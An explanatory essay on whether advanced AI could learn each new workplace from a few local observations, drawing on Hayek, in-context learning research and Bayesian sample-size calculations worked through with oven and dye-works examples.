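# Can advanced AI learn each new site cheaply from a few observations?

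## Why would each new site slow an AI down?

An AI system that does a job well in one place may do it badly in another. Two factories can have the same model of machine but differ in how worn it is, who supplies the raw material and what the night shift does when an alarm goes off. Hospitals, offices and homes differ in similar ways, and many of these differences aren't in any manual. People disagree about how much this will slow advanced AI down. Some expect that an AI will have to learn each site slowly and on the spot, however capable it becomes. They find this reassuring because a technology that spreads slowly gives people time to notice problems. Others expect that a sufficiently general learner will need only a few local observations, much as an electrician who has worked in hundreds of houses needs only a few minutes to get oriented in a new one.

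Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's self-driving taxis crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and began honking at one another in the middle of the night, next to blocks of flats. Honking at a car that comes too close is a sensible warning on a street, but it becomes a nuisance in a lot full of cars that all do it. The cars' skill on the road did nothing to prevent this.

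### What it costs to learn a site

A site is a particular place of work with its own equipment, people, records and habits, such as a plant, a hospital, a home or a company's codebase (the program code it maintains). Site variation means the differences between sites that change which action is right. A pressure gauge that reads too high counts as site variation, but the colour of a factory's walls usually doesn't. Local knowledge is what one must know about a site to act well there, whether or not anyone has written it down.

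To become competent at one more site, an AI needs computing, local observations, and time, and its mistakes while learning can do harm. One of these four can be tiny while another is enormous, so it matters which one people mean when they call a site easy or hard to learn.

Suppose an AI has run a bottling line well for a year, and its owner installs a copy on the same model of line in a second plant. The copy uses some processor time to study the new plant's logs, and it needs some readings and corrections from the new line. At this plant, the syrup thickens in cold weather, so the valves underfill the bottles. The copy might discover the problem from one cold morning's readings, which would take very few observations and almost no computing. But if it starts work in June, it may have to wait until November for a cold morning, and more processing power wouldn't shorten the wait. If the plant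 had ten years of old logs, the copy could instead read a vast number of observations in an afternoon.

The fourth part, harm, arises when the copy has to find out how fast the line can run before bottles break. The quickest way is to run it too fast, which gives an answer within a minute but breaks some bottles. This is exploration, which means acting to learn something and not only to get the task done. The same experiment would be indefensible on a machine that doses patients.

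The work needed at each new site also depends on how the model learns. Pretraining is the large, one-time training that sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it that normally stay fixed in use. It takes a great deal of computing, but the developer does it once and every copy benefits, so it doesn't add to the work at each site. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, in this case using data from one site. Somebody has to collect that data first, and the resulting model is adapted to that site. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the model's context, which is the text, images or sensor readings available to it when it answers or acts. Examples or experience in the context can change the model's behaviour by themselves. For example, an engineer can pass on some local knowledge in seconds by pasting last month's fault log into the context.

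But an AI loses what it has learned about a site when its context ends, unless somebody saves that knowledge and supplies it again. According to Microsoft's *AI at work*, today's AI approaches each task "like a new hire on day one", and its user has to explain again where the data are, how to format the output and which standards apply. Microsoft sells software meant to solve this problem. Contexts also have a limited size, which is one reason *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes packaging an organisation's knowledge specially for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A model capable of continual learning, which keeps and builds on what it learns in use over weeks or months, would not need these repeated explanations.

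### The argument for optimism

Laid out in steps, the reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. Acting well at a site depends on the particulars of that site.
2. These particulars are in no training set, and no copy of the AI working elsewhere has met them.
3. An AI can learn them only by spending time at the site.
4. So even a very capable AI that anybody can copy freely will spread slowly.
5. Slow spread leaves people time to notice problems and respond.

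When an employee leaves a plant, her replacement has to learn it again, whereas an AI could learn the plant once and pass that knowledge to all its copies. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who writes about AI, has imagined Google making a million copies of AI counterparts of its star engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact" (quoted in Second Thoughts). Those copies would all know Google's codebase, but they would still be unfamiliar with the next company's unwritten conventions.

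However, the fourth step does not follow from the third. Even if an AI must spend time at each site, it might need only an afternoon, in which case the spread may not be slow. The optimist must also assume that a thousand copies could not spend that time at a thousand sites at once.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source is from economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a central board could not run an economy as well as many separate owners and managers could, because experts in general rules lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include knowing of a machine that stands idle part of the day, surplus stock that a firm can use during an interruption, or a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. He considered it common knowledge in business that firms with the same technical facilities produce at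 very different costs.

Hayek argued that a central board would receive this local knowledge as statistics, which have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may decide the matter. Information about the outside world is much easier to get to a factory. If tin becomes scarce somewhere, its price rises, and a manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know the cause. No single number can summarize his factory for outsiders in the same way. Local facts also go out of date, since for Hayek economic problems arise only because things change. He concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot".

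This strongly supports the first step of the optimist argument and gives fair support to the second. For the third, Hayek offers little more than the observation that people spend a large part of their working lives learning particular jobs. His conclusion was about who should make decisions, and he set no limit on how quickly a newcomer could learn. An AI installed in the factory, with its own sensors and the authority to act, seems closer to his "man on the spot" than to the distant board.

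A more relevant modern source is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades to unfold. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products, early adoption, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that follow, and they see limits on the speed of each. They bring up local knowledge when discussing what AI can be trained on. Much of what an organisation knows, they write, is tacit and unwritten, "much less in a form that can be learned passively". "Tacit" is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for what people can do but cannot readily put into words.

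Others have made the same point about particular kinds of work. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us for now* says that only experts in the field can currently pass on tacit knowledge, and that someone must put it into words before an AI can use it. In software, *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research that treats undocumented business rules and operating conventions as a limit on what AI coding agents can do.

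Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of learning that has to happen in the world. Second Thoughts compares Waymo's roughly twenty years of development with the three hours AlphaZero took to become better at chess than any human. AlphaZero could generate its own experience by playing against itself, while every stage of the car's development had to wait for field trials. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra divided the limit into two parts. Developers must wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may be reluctant to serve as guinea pigs in the meantime. These are the elapsed time and harm described above, and more computing doesn't directly reduce either. But the twenty years went into developing the driver, and the argument about sites depends on what it takes to add one more city.

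Narayanan and Kapoor connect slow spread with safety. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so society has many points at which to intervene and less reason to worry about the speed of development. But they treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say a reader may accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

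Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on regulation, safety concerns, users' habits and slow institutions as well as local knowledge. Those other barriers could delay even an AI that learned every plant in a minute. The five-step argument relies on local knowledge alone. It adds that this barrier holds however capable the AI is and however many copies exist, and it treats the resulting delay as a protection in its own right. Those additions go beyond anything in Hayek, and they put more weight on learning at the site than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

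### The reply

According to the reply, an AI must still find out how each site differs, but learning a site is itself a skill that it can acquire beforehand from other sites. The electrician has never seen this house, but she knows the few ways in which houses of its age tend to be wired, and she can tell from the fuse box which one she is dealing with. Her expectations about a new site before she has observed anything there are called a prior. *Second Thoughts* suggests a similar answer on behalf of those who expect fast change: people had to rearrange jobs around earlier technologies, but AI might adapt itself to the job. Experts may not have to put their knowledge into words first. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* cites a report by Cho and colleagues that language models can extract useful tacit knowledge by observing what experts do.

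An earlier form of this dispute dates from 2017. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, had published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. They disagreed about whether a mind can cope with a situation it was not made for, though neither was writing about factories.

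Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also asked whether a newborn human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use its eight limbs or even survive a few days. Human brains have built-in assumptions about hands, a mouth and a pair of eyes, and he thought that intelligence could not begin to develop without a body and surroundings that match them.

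Yudkowsky replied to the theorem with a coin. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin's bias, and has seen M heads and N tails, can estimate the chance of heads on the next toss by a rule that goes back to Laplace:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives tails a chance of one in six. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate for heads will probably be near three quarters within a dozen tosses and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. The same rule works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. The rule has an advantage in our world because past tosses help predict future ones. It would have none in worlds where they don't, which the theorem weights equally with ours. A person is a more general learner than the rule, because people also notice repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails.

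He used the coin to describe the octopus case as well. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like a learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. If the coin's true rate of heads is 73%, this learner is right from the first toss. If the true rate is 7%, it learns slowly, and the formula still puts its estimate at 13% after a typical run of a thousand tosses. A learner that started without those imagined tosses would be at about 8% after a hundred. Experience of other sites can therefore slow a learner down at a site that is unlike them, which is a difficulty for the electrician too.

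Yudkowsky suggested getting around this problem by varying the experience. He conjectured that a system that practised for three days on controlling randomly generated bodies might then be able to learn any body of that general class quickly. Everyone agrees that a general learner needs some experience of a new situation, but he argued more firmly that this does not mean it needs a lot, or that the learning takes three decades rather than three days.

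He also wrote that knowing the coin's bias in advance gives little advantage over learning it, unless the first few tosses are very important to your survival. That concession matters a good deal for factories and hospitals, where a learner may need only a dozen observations but still do serious damage while getting them.

The optimist therefore has to defend a stronger version of the third step than usual, namely that any learner must take a long time to learn a site, even if it has practised on thousands of others. Those who disagree have to defend the assumption behind the electrician example, that the next site differs from earlier ones in ways a learner could have come to expect, and that the learner can find out which differences apply without breaking anything important.

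## How does a model adapt without retraining?

A language model can learn in context from as few as two examples, without any change to its weights. If the context contains *maison → house*, *chat → cat* and then *chien →*, the model continues with *dog*, even without an instruction to translate. How much a model can learn this way depends on what it learned during pretraining.

A developer can train a model on millions of short sequences, each a list of input-output pairs connected by one hidden rule, or task, that changes from one sequence to the next. The model has to predict each output from the pairs before it, and training adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller. Because the rule keeps changing, the errors shrink only if the weights come to hold a procedure for working out the rule from the earlier pairs, rather than a single rule. After training, that procedure can run on any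 list of examples that someone puts in the context.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that ordinary text, though not arranged in pairs, has a similar effect because it is coherent. A recipe stays a recipe throughout, so a model must infer what sort of document it is reading to predict the later words well. Given a prompt made of examples, the model infers the concept they share. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts of this kind and trained transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older type) on it. Both learned in context, which suggests that the ability depends a lot on the training data.

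### An average over possible tasks

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. On this reading, the model starts with a set of tasks that it considers possible and predicts an average of what they would each predict, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples. In symbols, the prediction for a new input x is

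p₁·f₁(x) + p₂·f₂(x) + … + p_M·f_M(x), where p_i = π_i·L_i / (π₁·L₁ + … + π_M·L_M)

M is the number of possible tasks, and f_i(x) is the output that task i would give for x. The prior π_i is the weight of task i before any examples, which reflects how common the task was in training. The likelihood L_i is how probable the outputs in the context would be if task i were the right one. Multiplying π_i by L_i and dividing by the sum of these products over all M tasks gives p_i, the weight of task i after the examples. If the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance σ², the likelihood is proportional to exp(−S_i / 2σ²), where S_i is the sum of the squared differences between the observed outputs and the corresponding values of f_i(x).

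Suppose opening a valve by one turn adds 1, 2 or 3 litres a minute to the flow, depending on the plant, and all three kinds of valve were equally common in training. The flow meter's noise has a standard deviation of half a litre a minute, so σ² is 0.25. At a new plant, the measured flow rises by 2.1 litres a minute after one turn. The weights become 7% for the 1-litre valve, 77% for the 2-litre valve and 16% for the 3-litre valve, and the model predicts a rise of about 2.09 litres a minute for the next single turn. The valve is then opened by two turns, and the measured flow rises by 3.9 litres a minute. After these two observations, the 2-litre valve has more than 99.9% of the weight.

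But if this plant's valve really adds 5 litres a turn, nearly all the weight goes to the 3-litre valve, which fits the readings least badly, and the prediction settles at 3 litres. More readings wouldn't change this, because the 5-litre valve has a prior of zero and so its weight stays at zero. Yudkowsky's coin-tosser, with its 98 imaginary tosses, was slow to correct itself, but it eventually did because it gave every rate of heads some chance.

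Training a neural network to minimise squared error pushes it towards this Bayesian average because, as is well known, no other way of using the examples has a lower average squared error on the training tasks. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove that the predictions of a large enough transformer with enough training data can come as close to the average as one likes. The network doesn't have to hold a list of tasks or multiply any likelihoods to do this.

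### The linear-function experiment

The standard laboratory case comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each task was a linear function of 20 numbers,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with 20 coefficients w drawn at random. The transformer saw some inputs with their outputs, then a new input, and had to predict its output. It was a small model of 9.5 million weights, built like OpenAI's GPT-2 but trained from scratch on these problems alone, without any text. Over the whole of training it met 32 million different functions. Garg and colleagues then tested it on functions it had never met.

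With 20 unknowns and no noise, 20 examples give 20 equations, enough to solve for every coefficient. Least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line to data, does so exactly. The transformer needed roughly as many examples as unknowns to get close, and about twice as many to be nearly exact. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With fewer than 20 examples, too few to recover the whole function, it did about as well as least squares.

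Memorization can't explain this. If the model had used the most similar of the 32 million functions from training, its error would have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a version on only 10,000 distinct functions. The best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but this version did almost as well as the one trained on 32 million.

The choice of training tasks changed how many examples the model needed. A transformer trained on linear functions with only 3 non-zero coefficients out of 20 had an error of 0.09 after 10 examples, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard method that looks for solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Another transformer, trained on small neural networks as its tasks, could also learn linear functions, but its error after 20 examples was 0.34, compared with 0.02 for the model trained on linear functions. It had to allow for many more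 possible shapes, so each example narrowed down the answer less.

Garg and colleagues also changed the problems after training. Tripling the coefficients had a limited effect, with an error of 0.028 after 40 examples. Tripling the inputs raised the error to 0.58, although the rule was still linear and least squares would have solved it exactly. The model had therefore learned a version of linear regression that worked well only for inputs of about the size seen in training. In another test, the new input pointed in a direction that none of the examples covered. The model answered with roughly zero, which is the best any learner could do in that case. Similarly, a plant's summer logs may contain no information about how its syrup behaves in the cold.

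### Does the model select a known task or learn a new one?

The valve example involves only selection from a list, while the linear-function experiment looks more like learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that the same kind of transformer can do either, depending on how many tasks it trains on. They used linear functions with 8 unknowns and up to 16 noisy examples, and varied the number of distinct functions in training up to about a million.

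They compared the transformer with two ideal learners. The first, a list-keeper, has the exact list of training functions and averages over them with the formula above. The second, a generalist, allows for any coefficients but treats small ones as more likely than large ones. Its best method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps noisy data from producing extreme coefficients.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the list-keeper, doing very well on functions from training and poorly on new ones. With more functions, it behaved more like the generalist. Longer training on the same functions made the model behave more like the list-keeper until the number of functions passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, after which longer training made it better at functions outside the list.

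This is surprising because a predictor that considers only the listed training tasks has the lowest possible training error, so the training objective doesn't reward a model for going beyond the list. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the result non-Bayesian, although the transformer's predictions matched a Bayesian average with a much broader prior than its training data justified.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of unknowns doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible functions grew exponentially. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI on the variety of real workplaces. The experiment also suggests that a model may learn less about the next plant from ten years of logs from fifty plants than from a few weeks of logs from each of several thousand.

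However, the new functions in this experiment were still linear, and their coefficients came from the same bell curve as those of the training functions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of the training functions as well as their number. They drew the coefficients from a limited region of the possible directions, then widened it. When the region was narrow, the transformer could learn new functions only from within it. Once the region was wide enough, the transformer could learn functions from anywhere in the space.

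Changing the form of the rule had a more drastic effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained one transformer on linear functions, another on quadratic functions and a third on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two kinds. Given enough examples, each transformer's error came close to that of the best fit from the kind of function it was trained on. For example, the model trained on lines fitted roughly the best straight line to a curve. Models trained on several kinds of function tended to use whichever of those kinds had the lowest error on the new problem.

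Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They invented a random rule that sorted words into ten classes, and after many examples the model's accuracy was still close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and copy the answer. The rule was learnable, since a GPT-2-style model handled it well after training on such rules.

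These results seem to conflict with those of Garg and colleagues, but *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. The paper treats each linear task as a list of coefficients. The span of the training tasks is the set of all lists that can be made by adding up multiples of the training lists. Suppose the correct valve setting depends only on temperature in some training plants and only on pressure in others. If it depends on both in a new plant, the new task's coefficients lie in the span, and Kwon and colleagues prove that the model can learn the task in context, even though that combination never occurred in training. If the setting instead depends on humidity, which had no effect in any training plant, the coefficients lie outside the span. The model's error grows as a new task points further away from the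 span.

The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer, though Kwon and colleagues also report experiments with ordinary transformers and nonlinear rules. A related theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) also requires a long enough prompt, and the required length grows with the number of task families in training. In Garg's experiment, the training coefficients pointed in every direction, so the span included every linear function but not quadratic functions.

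Many jobs consist of steps, and familiar steps can combine in an enormous number of ways. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study tasks with T steps, each of which can take one of D forms. With 5 steps and 10 forms, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible tasks. They prove that a model can in principle learn all D^T tasks after training on a number roughly proportional to D, which here means tens or perhaps hundreds. In their experiments, transformers that wrote out intermediate steps generalised in this way on logical puzzles called sparse parities, and the team extended the result to arithmetic and translation. A warehouse whose receiving, labelling and packing procedures are each familiar from elsewhere might therefore be easy to learn, even if no other warehouse combines them that way.

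### How much error should a shift cause?

Real sites will never match the training data exactly, so it helps to know how quickly performance falls as they diverge. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that divides the error into a part due to pretraining and a part due to the local examples:

error ≤ 4R·√((χ² + 1)·E) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the outputs. E is how much worse the trained model does than the ideal Bayesian average on the training distribution, and it falls with a bigger model and more pretraining. B is the error the ideal average makes on the new tasks, and it falls as the site supplies more examples. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the distribution of new tasks differs from that of the training tasks.

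For instance, suppose 1 in 100 training plants used a certain type of boiler, and a customer installs the model only in plants of that type. Then χ² + 1 is 100, and its square root is 10, so the part of the bound that contains E is ten times as large as without the shift. More pretraining can make up for this increase. But if no training plant had such a boiler, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

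Within those limits the model adapts very well, though some tasks are harder to infer than others. A language model can infer from two examples that a list pairs academic subfields with their fields, but it typically needs more to infer why "Cat" should map to 10 (C is the third letter of the alphabet, the word has three letters, and 3 × 3 + 1 = 10). Ma and colleagues prove that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard regression problems learns each new one at the best rate possible for its difficulty, without being given that difficulty. Even a method given the distribution of the new tasks in advance couldn't improve on that rate.

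A developer who expects unusual sites could include more of them in training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) examines the effect of this choice by comparing training distributions with different tails, which describe how quickly tasks become rare as they get more extreme. Under a bell curve, a task ten standard deviations from the average is about 10¹⁶ times rarer than one at five, whereas under a heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the distance might make tasks only sixteen times rarer. Heavy tails help a model identify the right task when new tasks differ from those in training. But when training data is limited, they make the model generalise less well overall, because a few extreme cases make up much of what it learns from. The paper's experiments with simulated random processes support both findings.

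A bound from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, measures the shift as a distance and keeps it separate from the number of local examples. Up to constant factors, the model's extra error compared with the best predictor of its type is at most

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N + W

T is the number of training tasks, N is the number of examples per task, and k is the number of examples at the new site. The total number of inputs and outputs is d, and s describes how complex the variety of tasks is. W is roughly how much the training tasks would have to change, on average, to become the new ones.

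This upper bound on the error rises in direct proportion to W, the distance between the old tasks and the new one. It also includes a term that depends on k, the number of local examples, and that more pretraining can't remove. Even a model trained on every other factory may therefore need some examples from this one. Because W doesn't shrink as k grows, the bound doesn't guarantee that local examples can make up for a large shift.

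This is only an upper limit on the error, though, and it's often far above the actual error. Garg's problems have 20 inputs and one output, so d is 21, and halving the k term would take about two million times as many examples. But the error of Garg's transformer fell more than thirtyfold when it was given 40 examples instead of 20. The bound is so loose here because it also has to hold for very irregular tasks, and Garg's linear functions are far simpler.

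### Patterns that exist only in the context

All of these results concern models that predict numbers. An AI at a new site would also have to notice how the place is organised and then use that knowledge for a different purpose. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this with an artificial map in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They assigned everyday words to positions on a hidden grid or line and showed the model which words were neighbours, usually through a random walk from word to word. Then they gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to another word.

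Lepori and colleagues examined the internal representations of the smaller open models, from Google's Gemma 3 and the OLMo 2 families. As the walk went on, the representations of neighbouring words became similar, so the network contained the layout of the map. But the models mostly failed to apply the rule, and Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert. On the smaller grid, with 16 words, the models scored about 40% at best, while repeating a random neighbour from the walk would score about a third on the simplest rules.

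GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions, which reason in writing before they answer, did better. Some of them solved a fair share of the problems on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, even after a walk of 1,500 steps. When the prompt listed the coordinates of each word, the two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly. So they could follow the rule, but had trouble working out the map and using it.

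These models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. An AI agent that can write code might also avoid the problem, because a short program could recover such a grid from the list of steps. The difference between showing a model examples and telling it the layout is still relevant to sites. A log of which pump started after which is like the random walk, and a piping diagram is like the list of coordinates. An engineer who spends an hour drawing the diagram may help the model more than another year of logs would. But as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, there is no such diagram for much of what people know about a workplace.

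### Familiar mixtures and new kinds of difference

The theory predicts that a model should quickly learn a new site that differs from others in familiar ways, even if the combination is new. For example, if the training data covered liquids that thicken in the cold and valves that underfill when a liquid is thick, the model may need only one cold morning's readings from the bottling plant where syrup thickens to connect the two, even if no plant in training had both problems.

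A new kind of difference should take longer to learn, and the model may not detect it. Suppose the bottles come out underfilled whenever the factory next door draws water from the same main, and no site in training depended on a neighbour in this way. A model that behaves like those of Wang and colleagues would choose the nearest familiar explanation, perhaps worn valves, and further readings might only make it more confident. It would then recommend replacing valves that are working properly.

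Somebody could catch this mistake by checking how well the favoured task fits the readings. The weights in the Bayesian average only compare the known tasks with one another, so a task can have 99.9% of the weight and still fit badly. In the valve example, the model predicted 3 extra litres from a turn that added 5. That gap is four standard deviations, and it would recur with every reading. An error that doesn't shrink as examples accumulate therefore suggests that the site differs in a way the model has no pattern for. The model may then need a written explanation from someone who knows the plant, or fine-tuning on local data, and either would add to the cost of the site.

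Nobody can yet predict from theory alone how often a real factory or hospital would differ in a way that is new to the model. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the training tasks, but Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks or measure their diversity. A difference that looks new to a plant's engineers may not be new to a model trained on text about thousands of other plants.

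## How many observations would a perfect learner need?

Even a perfect learner would need some observations at most new sites, and a short calculation shows how many. Suppose sites differ in one number, such as how far a bakery's oven runs above or below the temperature on its dial. The learner knows the average of this number across all sites and how much it varies between them. At the new site, it takes readings, each with a small error, and combines them optimally with what it already knows.

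Three standard deviations describe the problem. T is the spread of true values across sites. S is the noise in one local observation, or how far it typically falls from the site's true value. E is the acceptable error in the final estimate. If everything follows a bell curve, the true value lies within E of the estimate about two times in three, and within 2E about 95 times in 100.

Statisticians call one divided by the square of a standard deviation the precision, and precisions add up when the errors are independent. Earlier knowledge supplies a precision of 1/T² and each local observation adds 1/S², so after n observations

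1/E² = 1/T² + n/S²

Solving for n gives

n = S²·(1/E² − 1/T²)

This calculation is the Bayesian average from the previous section applied to a single number. No method does better on average, so even a learner with unlimited computing power needs this many observations. Some real models come close to this ideal in the laboratory. For example, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues imitated ridge regression, which is the same calculation with several unknown numbers instead of one.

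### An oven and a dye works

Suppose that ovens differ from their dials by about 10 °C (T = 10), that a thermometer reading is accurate to 2 °C (S = 2), and that the baker needs to know the offset to within 1 °C (E = 1). The formula gives 4 × (1 − 0.01) = 3.96, so four readings are enough, and the baker can take them before baking anything. Someone who had never used an oven would also need four, because ovens vary so much more than thermometer readings that experience with other ovens hardly helps.

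Suppose a factory makes dye in batches, and the yield is the share of the raw material that ends up as dye. The average yield differs by only about 2 percentage points from one factory to another (T = 2), but single batches at the same factory vary by 10 points (S = 10). To learn this factory's average to within 1 point, the learner needs 100 × (1 − 0.25) = 75 batches, compared with 100 if it knew nothing about other factories. That takes 75 days at one batch a day, or nearly a year and a half at one batch a week.

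The learner is still useful in the meantime, because it updates its best estimate after every batch. If works yield 80% on average and the first ten batches at this one average 86%, the estimate after those ten is 81.7%. It moves less than a third of the way to 86% because ten such noisy batches could easily average 6 points too high by luck.

Learning time also depends heavily on the tolerance E. At the dye works, the learner needs 20 batches if the tolerance is 1.5 points instead of 1, and 375 if it is half a point. Some decisions require no local observations. If the owner would change the recipe only at a works yielding less than 70%, and works cluster within 2 points of 80%, the learner can leave the recipe alone on the first day.

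### What experience of other sites is worth

The formula can also be written as

n + S²/T² = S²/E²

The right-hand side is the number of observations that a learner with no earlier knowledge would need. Perfect knowledge of all the other sites therefore replaces exactly S²/T² local observations, or 25 batches at the dye works and one twenty-fifth of a reading at the oven. It can't replace more, however many other sites the learner has studied, because the learner can learn only the average and the spread from them, not where this site falls within that spread.

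Medical statisticians use the same ratio when they reuse control patients, the ones who don't get the new drug, from earlier trials so that a new trial needs fewer. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) caps the number of new patients that old ones can replace at the variance within trials divided by the variance between them, "irrespective of the amount of historical data". In one case, 930 control patients from 11 earlier trials were worth about 90 new ones. In another, where the trials differed more, 363 patients from four trials were worth about 20. But 14 patients from a single trial still counted as 7, so a small amount of past data can be worth a large fraction of its size.

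The same is true of plants. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* gives a formula for a learner that has studied just one other site. Its uncertainty about the new site has a variance of 2T², because both sites may differ from the average, plus any remaining uncertainty about the old site. One other dye works, known exactly, is therefore worth 12.5 batches, half of the maximum. Nine are worth 22.5, and the thousands after that add at most 2.5 in total.

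This assumes that the learner knows T, which it can't work out from one other site. If it underestimates T, it gives the average too much weight. Suppose the yield at this works is really 10 points below the average, five times the usual spread. After 75 batches the learner will typically put the difference at 7.5 points, because the prior still has a quarter of the weight. That estimate is wrong by 2.5 points, but the learner reports an error of 1. The calculation is right on average across sites only if they really are spread as the learner assumes.

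Lucas, Ren and colleagues studied this kind of model with several unknown numbers per task in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020). They prove that if the training tasks don't cover every possibility, no algorithm can bring its worst-case error on a new task to zero from a few examples of that task, even with unlimited data from every training task. In their simulations, adding training tasks cut the error a great deal at first, but the error then levelled off above zero. After that, observing the new task reduced the error more than adding training tasks did. They also found that past tasks help most when observations of the new task are noisy compared with the spread between tasks, as at the dye works.

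### How a more capable learner gets by with fewer

S²/T² limits what the learner can gain from knowing the average and spread of other sites. A capable learner can also use what it knows about the new site. The age of the reactor, the drawings of its stirrer and the hardness of the local water may help predict the yield before the first batch. In the formula, T then stands for the spread that remains after the prediction, and n falls quickly as T gets close to E.

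If documents and sensors reduce the unexplained spread between works from 2 points to 1.1, which means explaining 70% of the variance, the learner needs 18 batches from the dye works instead of 75. If they reduce the spread to 1 point or less, which means explaining at least 75% of the variance, it needs none, because its prediction is already accurate enough for the job.

Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) report a similar effect in multiple sclerosis trials. There, 1,936 earlier controls from the general patient population were worth about 45 new ones, while 412 from a more homogeneous group were worth about 63.

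The learner can also reduce S by measuring each batch more than once. Suppose the 10 points of noise combine an error of 6 points in the laboratory's measurement of the yield with real differences of 8 points between batches (6² + 8² = 10²). Measuring every batch many times would average away the laboratory's error, reducing S to 8 and the number of batches needed to 48. Repeated measurements can't reduce S below 8, because the batches themselves differ.

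To need fewer batches, the learner has to know why their yields differ. Perhaps damp raw material reduces the yield, and a moisture sensor lets the learner subtract this effect from each batch. If the corrected yields vary by only 5 points, 19 batches are enough. If documents also bring the unexplained spread down to 1.1, the learner needs only 5 batches.

| What the learner has to go on | T | S | Batches needed |
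|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other works | – | 10 | 100 |
| The average and spread of other works | 2 | 10 | 75 |
| The same, with a perfect laboratory | 2 | 8 | 48 |
| The same, with moisture corrections | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| Documents that explain 70% of the variance | 1.1 | 10 | 18 |
| Documents and moisture corrections | 1.1 | 5 | 5 |

This counts against the strong form of the third step in the optimist's argument. Learning the same works can take 75 weeks or 5, depending on what the learner understands about dye-making and what instruments it has. Both can improve without anyone spending more time at the site, but they shorten the learning only if there is something to read or measure that correlates with the yield. At a works with no drawings, no sensors and no records of its water supply, even a brilliant newcomer would still need 75 weeks.

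The formula also assumes that the observations' errors are independent. A sensor that takes a reading every second produces 86,400 readings a day, but if they all share that day's weather, they may be little more useful than one reading for learning how the works behaves in an average year.

### Causes that always vary together

In the bakery example, suppose the thermometer is also off by some fixed amount, typically 2 °C. Every reading then shows the oven's offset plus the thermometer's error. After a thousand readings, the learner knows the sum almost perfectly but has learned nothing about how it divides between the two. Its uncertainty about the oven can't fall below 1.96 °C, so it can't reach the 1 °C target however many readings it takes. Checking the thermometer in boiling water for a minute would mostly solve the problem.

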